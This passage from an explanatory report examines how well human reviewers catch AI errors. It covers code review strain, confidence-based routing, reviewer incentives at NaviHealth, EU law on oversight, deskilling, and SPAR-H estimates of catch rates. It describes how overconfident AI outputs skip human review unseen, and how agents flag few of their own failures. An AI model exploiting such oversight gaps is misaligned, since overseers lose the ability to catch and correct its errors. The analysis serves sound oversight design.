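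The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull request volume grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

At the company, some changes took longer, some got lighter review and some were released without review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The share of changes with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all changes. The share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

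If 68% of a volume 3.1 times as large received human review, people at the company reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, because the unreviewed share also rose, from 11% to 32%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled most of the extra load by approving more changes without comment. These numbers do not give the catch rate, because a reviewer may read a good change carefully and have no comment to make.

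This was a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found similar signs in code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for the others. Reviewers commented less even on code that showed no sign of AI, perhaps because they had more to get through or because AI reviewers had already made the obvious comments.

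Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume may lead developers to use AI for review. This saves less time than it appears to, because somebody may need to check the AI's comments too. In the same study, 89% of developers checked whether AI comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid.

### Whether reverts count escaped errors

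A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, so a rise in reverts could be a sign that more errors were escaping review. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes, and the share did not rise among developers after they started using AI. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out other downsides.

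That caution is right, because developers revert a change only if somebody notices a defect, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is better than writing a fix. AI may have made developers less likely to choose a revert, because an agent can write a fix in minutes. Reverts could therefore fall while escaped errors rise.

The study's other results do not settle the matter. He et al. estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before and 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. The extra fixes might have repaired new defects from AI-written code or older bugs that developers previously had no time for. The researchers could not tell which without data from the company's issue tracker. They also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix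 in the same repository than a new feature. This test misses fixes by colleagues and defects that take longer to appear.

Rapid growth also lowers the ratio of reverts to changes. If developers revert 2% of changes a month after merging them, and volume grows by 10% a month, each month's reverts equal about 1.8% of that month's changes.

A company would learn more by tracing each fixed bug and incident back to the change that caused it, then comparing changes that a person reviewed with those that nobody did. The comparison would need to adjust for risk, because teams probably send their riskiest changes to human reviewers.

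Software is also well suited to relaxing human review. Reid and colleagues point out that programs can verify much of an agent's code and that errors surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. A law firm that doubled its output and saw no increase in complaints would have even less reason to conclude that its error rate was stable.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

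If reviewers can't check everything, they should check the outputs most likely to be wrong. Confidence-based routing scores how likely each output is to be correct and sends a person only those that score below a threshold. The operator can set the threshold so that reviewers get only as many outputs as they have time to check.

The saving depends on both the system's accuracy and how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones. The first section compared two systems with almost equal accuracy. With 20,000 outputs a month and 3 minutes to review each, they would need 392 and 296 hours of review a month to reach the same reliability. An organisation that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up needing about a third more reviewer time.

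Because confident errors skip review, the catch rate for the whole service is

overall catch rate = share of errors sent to review × reviewers' catch rate

If routing sends 70% of errors to reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see, the service catches 56% of all errors. Even perfect reviewers could not raise that above 70%.

In the doubled service, reviewers have time for 12,500 of the 20,000 outputs. When the operator chose those outputs at random, reviewers received 62.5% of the errors, and 619 results were wrong. Routing would have to send reviewers about 70% of the errors to match hurried review of everything, and about 90% to bring the service back within its budget of 400 wrong results.

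Whether it achieves this depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the system is 99% confident in the 7,500 outputs it releases. If the scores are well calibrated, about 75 of those outputs are wrong, and the service produces 376 wrong results in total, just within its budget. If the system is overconfident and 4% of the released outputs are wrong, the total is 558.

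The reviewers would not see this problem. Both systems make 1,000 errors, so the more errors a system releases without review, the fewer reach the queue. The error rate in the queue is 7.4% for the well-calibrated system and only 5.6% for the overconfident one. A manager who judged the AI by what reviewers found would therefore prefer the worse system. Retraining the model on the reviewers' corrections might not help either, because those corrections contain no examples of its confident mistakes.

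Agents that carry out long tasks can also refer a case to a person when something looks wrong partway through. An agent, a tool or an automated check flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, so a rule that paused for human review at every flag would have missed more than two thirds of these failures. The true share of errors flagged may be higher, because the sample leaves out runs in which someone or something noticed an error and the agents recovered. An operator can find out how many errors its own routing misses only by having people check a random sample of the outputs released without review.

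## Authority, incentives, legal duties and skill in the reviewing organisation

A reviewer with enough time and good evidence may recognise that an output is wrong and approve it anyway. Some reviewers have no power to change the result, and others expect trouble if they do.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to affect what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. Review screens and workloads mostly affect information and self-control, while power and intentions depend more on the organisation's rules, its performance targets and whom it blames when something goes wrong.

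### Reviewers who cannot change the result

After the pandemic closed England's exam halls in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Student protests, rather than the advisers, led the government to abandon the algorithm's A-level grades four days after publishing them.

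Reviewers can also have formal authority that is useless in practice. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. A faulty sensor set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018. The crew raised the nose more than 20 times, but MCAS kept pushing it down again, and the aircraft crashed. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The crew fought the system for minutes, which does not fit well with the EDPS's view that this crash and a second one in 2019 were partly due to overreliance on automation. They were entitled to overrule MCAS but did not know how to make their corrections last. An office reviewer is in a similar position if a record they correct goes back to its old value the next time the software runs.

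### The personal cost of an override

Suppose that rejecting an output costs a reviewer h in extra work and explanation. If the rejection turns out to be mistaken, the reviewer also takes blame worth A. Approving a wrong output brings blame worth B, but only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability s. A reviewer who cares only about these costs, and who thinks the output is wrong with probability p, rejects it when

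p > (h + A)/(A + sB)

When h = 1, A = 10 and B = 100, and the organisation discovers a fifth of all wrong approvals, the reviewer rejects any output that seems more than 37% likely to be wrong. If the organisation discovers only one in 50, the reviewer has to be 92% sure that an output is wrong before rejecting it. Removing the blame for mistaken rejections lowers that 92% to 50%.

If the routine loss from rejecting instead rises from 1 to 3, with one wrong approval in 50 discovered, the threshold passes 100%. Even without automation bias, the reviewer then approves outputs that are certainly wrong, because a sure loss of 3 is worse than a 2% chance of losing 100.

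Most reviewers also care about the patient or customer, so they are reluctant to approve an error they have noticed, even if nobody else would discover it. The organisation controls many of their other incentives. It can make rejecting quicker, stop punishing reasonable rejections, or look harder for wrong approvals.

Incentives can also favour intervention over inaction. In Allegheny County, hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to overrule a mandatory label but not to follow it, which may partly explain why they investigated so many mislabelled cases.

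### A 1% target at UnitedHealth

The best-documented case of reviewers under pressure to agree with an algorithm is NaviHealth, which Ross and Herman (2023) investigated for the health news site STAT. NaviHealth manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought the company in 2020. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need to stay by comparing the patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients.

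A case manager, often a therapist by training, then collects the medical records, runs the algorithm, and either asks for more care or recommends that payment stop. A physician employed by NaviHealth makes the final decision.

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, NaviHealth's 2022 target for case managers was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast. In 2023 the company narrowed it to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined stays of all a manager's patients, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay 101 days at most. If one of the ten needed six extra days, the other nine would have to stay a combined five days less than forecast. The 2023 target also included short stays, so a patient who soon went back to hospital would apparently have helped the case manager meet it.

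Chance alone could make a good case manager miss such a target. Suppose a manager has 100 patients, each forecast to need 17 days. The forecasts are right on average, but the time patients actually need varies around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. The 1% tolerance allows 17 extra days on a total of 1,700, but the total has a standard deviation of 80 days. A manager who got every decision right would therefore miss the target about 42% of the time. The 8 days is an assumption, but recovery from strokes and broken hips varies enough to make a 1% tolerance very tight.

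Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including this one. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload.

Corrections were even harder to make because a patient got extra days only if the case manager asked for them and the physician agreed. If case managers challenged 80% of the forecasts that were too short, and physicians accepted half of those challenges, only 40% of the errors would be corrected. Both people had to object before anything changed, whereas a second reviewer usually gives an error another chance to be caught.

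Some physicians may not have read the challenges. In 2021 staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for continued care, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

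### UnitedHealth's denial

UnitedHealth says NaviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care and does not give employees incentives to do so. According to the company, medical directors make the adverse decisions using Medicare's coverage criteria, and the tool only helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. A spokesperson said that the 1% figure came from company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson added that if a case manager missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons, and that they would not apply it to an individual patient's care.

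The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The evidence about how managers enforced it is weaker because it comes mainly from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. Several also said that the algorithm was useful and that the problem was how the company applied it. The company's statement that physicians make the decisions is compatible with much of what the employees described, because a physician can sign every denial and still depend on a case manager who has learned not to ask for more time.

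Appeals gave the company little information about wrong denials. The patients' lawsuit alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces the widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate to the first figure. If both figures are right, patients appealed about 20 of every 10,000 denials and won about 18 of those appeals, and nobody independently examined the other 9,980 denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among unappealed denials may be much lower than 90%, but these figures don't show how much lower.

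Former employees said that when patients appealed, managers asked what had gone wrong and why the patient was not ready to go home. An appeal could therefore count against a case manager for failing to prepare the patient, even though it might have meant that the forecast stay was too short.

### Where the lawsuit stands

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man whose cover ended after about 19 days of rehabilitation, was among those who sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. As in the Cigna case, the lawsuit could continue because the insurer had promised human judgement. UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide members' insurance claims.

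In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the nH Predict algorithm works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations on post-acute care, and documents from its internal AI review board. It does not have to disclose the algorithm's source code, rules or data.

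The order also cites a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That finding does not separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of new staff and policies. UnitedHealth argued that the patients' requests rested on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The court has not yet ruled on whether the algorithm or the physicians made the decisions. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said the lawsuit "has no merit".

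On 1 September 2026 a magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The defence rests on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator, and it matters because the patients want part of their premiums back. They had argued in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth had known of that demand for years and raised the defence too late. The judge also moved the deadline for the patients' expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose other new dates. The court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the patients to ask to represent a wider class and a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027, but both dates may now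 be later.

### Who takes the blame after an accident

Reviewers may be discouraged from overriding a system day to day and still take the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

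One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed mistakes by the operators. But a light on their control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the reactor was losing coolant.

The self-driving car crash in Tempe partly fits this idea. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A year later they charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber's safety decisions had contributed to the crash. But according to the NTSB, an attentive operator could probably have prevented it or made it less severe, so she had more control than the people Elish mainly has in mind.

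In the formula above, a moral crumple zone means a very large B. This may make reviewers careful if they think discovery is likely. But if accidents are rare, an employee faces the small burden of objecting every day and may never face the serious consequences of a missed error. An employer can also tolerate a high B more easily than a reviewer can, because the employer doesn't bear it.

### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

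In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials must remain free to depart from the algorithm, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green has two objections to policies that require human oversight. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they follow bad recommendations, override good ones and have trouble judging how accurate an algorithm is. The second is that requiring oversight people can't provide gives a false sense of security and lets an agency justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing out that an official has the last word. The agency and the vendor can then avoid responsibility for any harm the algorithm causes.

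The experiments on automation bias give the first objection a lot of support, though not for every setting. For example, hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores. The second objection depends partly on what agencies would have done without oversight rules, which is harder to establish. Some might have dropped a weak algorithm, while others might have run it with no person involved. We can't determine from a survey of policies how many would have done each.

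Green would replace these policies with "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and give empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

### Nine reasons to put a person in the loop

Laws also bring people into automated decisions without saying what those people are for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how existing law requires a human in some decisions, encourages or discourages one in others, and occasionally prohibits one. The encouragement can be indirect. If a rule applies only to fully automated decisions, a company can avoid it by adding a person. Liability rules and rules that make human decisions harder to challenge can also encourage companies to add one.

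Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human in the loop might have. One is the corrective role, which includes catching errors. The person may also keep a system working in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or be held accountable. The remaining roles are to slow a process down, stand in for human values, deal with the public, and preserve a human job.

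The different roles of a human reviewer need different people and conditions. A reviewer who is there to be accountable only has to sign their name, which can take 1.2 seconds. A reviewer who is there to protect a benefits claimant's dignity can do so by treating them with respect, even while missing every error in the file. An error budget can give credit only for the corrective role, which is to catch errors. An organisation that appointed its reviewers for another purpose should not expect a high catch rate from them.

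Crootof and colleagues also describe what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after an old list of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see that an algorithm is bad at something, such as judging unusual cases, and add a person who is supposedly good at it, assuming that the pair will have the strengths of both. The pair may instead have the weaknesses of both, for instance if the process is slow and the person no longer judges independently. Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole system, including the technology, the person's working conditions and the organisation. They say regulators have done this with some success for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

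### The case for designing oversight properly

The EDPS accepts most of these criticisms but still regards human oversight as a necessary safeguard. It calls oversight meaningful when the person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective when it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Having a person present does not guarantee either. According to the EDPS, oversight has to be structured around the limits of both the system and its operators. The system should stop or hand over when conditions exceed its abilities, give operators confidence scores and a clear rationale, and have an interface that encourages critical thinking.

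The EDPS also proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and arrange oversight accordingly. One of its examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

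The EDPS and Green both reject oversight that exists only on paper, and both would accept oversight that demonstrably improves decisions. They differ on what should happen before anyone knows whether it does. The EDPS asks organisations to build better oversight, whereas Green would not let an agency start without evidence. In the worked example, an operator who followed Green would assume a catch rate of zero until a test showed a higher one. The operator would then expect 500 wrong results a month against a budget of 200, and could not launch the service with its present AI.

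Green's argument is stronger here, at least for decisions that can do serious harm. The designs the EDPS favours are sensible, but some sensible designs have failed in trials, so an organisation needs to test its own version. In the heart-sound experiment, for instance, asking people to judge before seeing the AI's output did not protect them from a failing AI.

### What data protection law asks of a reviewer

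Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

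The GDPR restricts certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer. European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions warn against fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

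The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A woman whose loan application had failed asked it for details of her score, and SCHUFA refused to reveal how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated and the agency, which did know, would not count as having made a decision.

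A decision can count as automated even if a person signs it, depending on how much that person relied on the machine. This is close to the presumption that the EDPS proposes. The court set no numerical test for drawing strongly on a score, and a low override rate alone would not prove that a reviewer had done so.

### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

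Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, questions whether a duty to promote awareness is enough, since automation bias also stems from the system's design and the setting in which people use it. Skitka's flight-task experiments support that doubt, because reminders to verify did nothing and training about automation bias helped only partly.

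Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is doubtful whether staff have the necessary authority if their manager penalises them for departing from the system's forecasts. The article does not mention performance targets, so courts or regulators will have to decide.

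They will not do so soon. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
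|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act | Biometrics, employment, education, migration, access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the EU's main general rule on whether a person must be involved in a significant automated decision.

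### No duty to measure the catch rate

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The AI Act comes nearest, because it requires providers to state their system's accuracy in its instructions and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand. A provider could choose the catch rate of trained overseers as one of those metrics, but the Act does not require this. The accuracy figure describes the AI before review, so it corresponds to q in the basic formula and does not measure d.

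American rules on health insurance have the same gap. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a physician or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and bars insurers from leaving denials to an AI. It also specifies what the professional must consider. But an insurer can comply even if its reviewers catch very few errors, and it doesn't have to measure how many they catch.

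Legislators may have good reasons not to set a minimum catch rate. The rate depends on the kind of error and the way it is measured, so a fixed minimum would invite organisations to test their reviewers on easy errors. Requiring organisations to measure the rate and disclose their method would partly avoid this problem. It would also produce the empirical evidence that Green wants agencies to give before they rely on a reviewer.

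### Bainbridge's ironies

Requiring overseers to be competent raises a difficulty that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they regard people as unreliable, but then leave people to do the parts they could not automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

Physical skills decline without use, and so does the ability to recall the right knowledge quickly. People develop that knowledge only by doing the work and seeing the results. When the machine fails, conditions are usually abnormal, so the person who takes over needs more skill than an ordinary operator, despite having had less practice.

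Bainbridge also saw that the loss of skill from automation would take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it by hand, but their successors will never have them. De-Arteaga and colleagues left open whether the same problem would affect hotline workers who joined after the risk score was introduced. An organisation that measures its reviewers' catch rate in the first year after introducing AI may overestimate how well later hires will do, because its current reviewers learned the job without AI.

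Judging an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing one. Chris Rudge, for example, could spot the invented book in Deloitte's report because he knew the field. But some skills may become unnecessary. Checking an AI's written output is also a different task from taking control of a chemical plant, and a reviewer can usually pause to look something up.

### Colonoscopists after AI arrived

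Direct evidence of skill loss from AI is recent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the video while a doctor examines the bowel.

After the centres introduced the software, they used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

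| Examinations | Number | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It was still significantly lower after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. In the second period, the detection rate was 2.9 points higher with AI than without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

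The catch rate can't be calculated from the detection rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed. If adenomas were equally common in both periods, doctors found them in about a fifth fewer of the patients who had them, which would be a large loss in three months.

The study was observational, so something other than AI that changed between the periods may explain the results. Workload is an obvious candidate, since the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment did not capture. The results come from only 19 doctors using one kind of software.

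Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors who had done thousands of examinations probably did not forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark one, and searched less carefully when it was off. That habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge. Researchers could test which of the two happened by asking the doctors to search recorded examinations without time pressure. If they still missed more adenomas than before, they would have lost some ability to recognise them, whereas a normal score would suggest that they had changed how they searched.

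Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Companies could similarly have reviewers do some cases without AI. The Polish result suggests that this may not be enough on its own, because the doctors were still doing 47% of their examinations without the software when their detection rate fell.

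## Estimating how many errors get past review

An operator planning a new service has to estimate its reviewers' catch rate before they have reviewed anything. The basic formula is only a starting point, because reviewers may incorrectly fix an error they catch, and they catch some kinds of error far more often than others.

### Imperfect repair and different kinds of error

Let g be the repair rate, the share of caught errors that the reviewer turns into correct results. The reviewer has to both catch and repair an error for the result to be right, which happens with probability dg, so

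final error rate = q(1 − dg) + (1 − q)f

In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, reviewers caught 45% of silent defects and repaired 88% of those, so only 39% of the defects ended in correct code. If a reviewer can block a wrong output instead of repairing it, g is 100%, though a customer may be left waiting.

To allow for different kinds of error, the operator gives each kind its own rates and adds them up:

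final error rate = q₁(1 − d₁g₁) + q₂(1 − d₂g₂) + … + (1 − q)f

Here q₁ is the share of outputs with the first kind of error, q₂ is the share with the second, and q is their total. Suppose the 500 monthly errors in the worked example fall into three kinds, and reviewers repair everything they catch. The catch rates below are invented, but they average 80%, as before.

| Kind of error | Wrong outputs | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
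|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious on reading | 300 | 95% | 15 |
| Visible only after a look at the records | 150 | 70% | 45 |
| Something missing from the output | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| All | 500 | 80% | 100 |

Now suppose a new model makes only 60 of the obvious errors but as many of the others as before. The AI error rate falls from 5% to 2.6%. An operator who still assumed a catch rate of 80% would expect 52 errors to get past review, but 88 would, because most of the remaining errors are the kinds reviewers often miss. The average catch rate falls to 66% without any reviewer getting tired or careless. The same may happen with legal citations if AI models stop inventing cases but keep misdescribing real ones.

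The average catch rate measured on one model's outputs is a poor guide to the rate for the next model. The operator needs at least a rough catch rate for each kind of error, especially the rare kinds that do the most damage.

### When review makes results worse

Review increases the number of wrong results when reviewers spoil more correct outputs than they rescue wrong ones. If they repair every error they catch, that happens when

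qd < (1 − q)f

Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, and reviewers catch 20% of its errors and spoil 1% of its correct outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 20 of them, miss 80 and spoil 99 correct outputs, so the service ends with 179 wrong results, compared with 100 without review.

Even reviewers who caught every error would hardly help here, because they would remove 100 errors but spoil 99 correct outputs. With a false correction rate of 1%, review adds as many errors as it removes at an AI error rate of 4.8% if reviewers catch 20% of errors, and at 1.0% if they catch them all. Organisations seldom measure the false correction rate, although it matters more than the catch rate when the AI is accurate.

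The condition treats all wrong results as equally bad. In the example, review prevents 20 escaped errors but introduces 99 false corrections, so it still reduces total harm if an escaped error is more than about five times as harmful as a false correction. Reviewing commands that could destroy a database can therefore be worthwhile even with a very low catch rate. Turning down a good loan applicant does harm of roughly the same size as approving a bad loan, so a loan officer would need to be much more accurate for review to be worthwhile.

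One way to reduce false corrections without much extra work is to have a second person check only the outputs that the first reviewer rejects, as Doctronic does with its physicians' objections. Suppose the AI gets 100 of 10,000 outputs wrong, and the first reviewer rejects 80 of those along with 99 correct ones. The second person then checks 179 outputs instead of 10,000. If that person upholds 90% of the justified rejections and 30% of the mistaken ones, 28 errors get past review and 30 correct outputs end up wrong. That makes 58 wrong outputs, compared with 119 when the first reviewer's rejections are final.

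This result depends heavily on the second person upholding 90% of the justified rejections. If they upheld only 30% of those too, 76 errors would escape and the total would be 106, slightly worse than no review. At NaviHealth, where extra days of care also needed a second person's agreement, staff said one physician kept refusing it.

### Human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate human error from little data, because serious accidents at nuclear plants are rare. They use human reliability analysis, which Boring (2012) describes in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*. Analysts break a job into steps, identify the conditions that make mistakes at each step more or less likely, and calculate a human error probability. Where they lack data, they use expert judgement.

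The psychologist Alan Swain presented the first formal method of human reliability analysis, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in 1962. His group at Sandia Laboratories was then working on the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a refined version became central to how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges the safety of power plants. A 2009 review counted 39 such methods, many of which borrow from THERP.

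SPAR-H, published in 2005, is a simplified descendant of THERP that fits on a worksheet. It starts with a nominal error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. Diagnosis covers all kinds of thinking, from interpreting a confusing situation to deciding to act, so recognising that an AI output is wrong would be a diagnosis. Clicking "reject" would be an action, like pressing a button.

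The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the Commission's staff, give the full set. These are the main ones for diagnosis under three of the conditions:

| Condition | Favourable | Nominal | Unfavourable | Worst |
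|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.1 (extra) | 1 | 10 (barely adequate) | Certain failure (inadequate) |
| Complexity | 0.1 (obvious) | 1 | 2 (moderate) | 5 (high) |
| Interface | 0.5 (good) | 1 | 10 (poor) | 50 (missing or misleading) |

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains the ratings. Time is "barely adequate" when a person has exactly as much as the task requires. A moderately complex task has some ambiguity and several variables. An interface is poor if its design hinders the task, for instance because the operator can't see a necessary instrument from the controls.

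### A worked SPAR-H estimate

Suppose a reviewer has just enough time for each output, the outputs are moderately complex, and the evidence is scattered over several systems. The multipliers are 10, 2 and 10, so their product is 200. Multiplying the nominal 0.01 by 200 gives 2, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H has an adjustment for such cases. If n is the nominal probability and M the product of the multipliers, then

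error probability = nM / (n(M − 1) + 1)

With n = 0.01 and M = 200, the adjusted probability is 2/2.99, or about 0.67. The adjustment in effect multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result can approach 1 but never exceed it. Here, the nominal odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99.

For a reviewer looking at a wrong output, this is an estimated miss rate of 67%, or a catch rate of 33%. Building the case up one condition at a time shows how much each contributes:

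| Conditions | Combined multiplier | Miss rate | Escaped errors out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nominal | 1 | 1% | 5 |
| Moderately complex outputs | 2 | 2% | 10 |
| The same, with barely adequate time | 20 | 20% | 100 |
| The same, with a poor interface as well | 200 | 67% | 334 |

The third row happens to have the same 80% catch rate as the worked example. In the fourth row, the 95 false corrections bring the total to 429 wrong results, more than twice the error budget.

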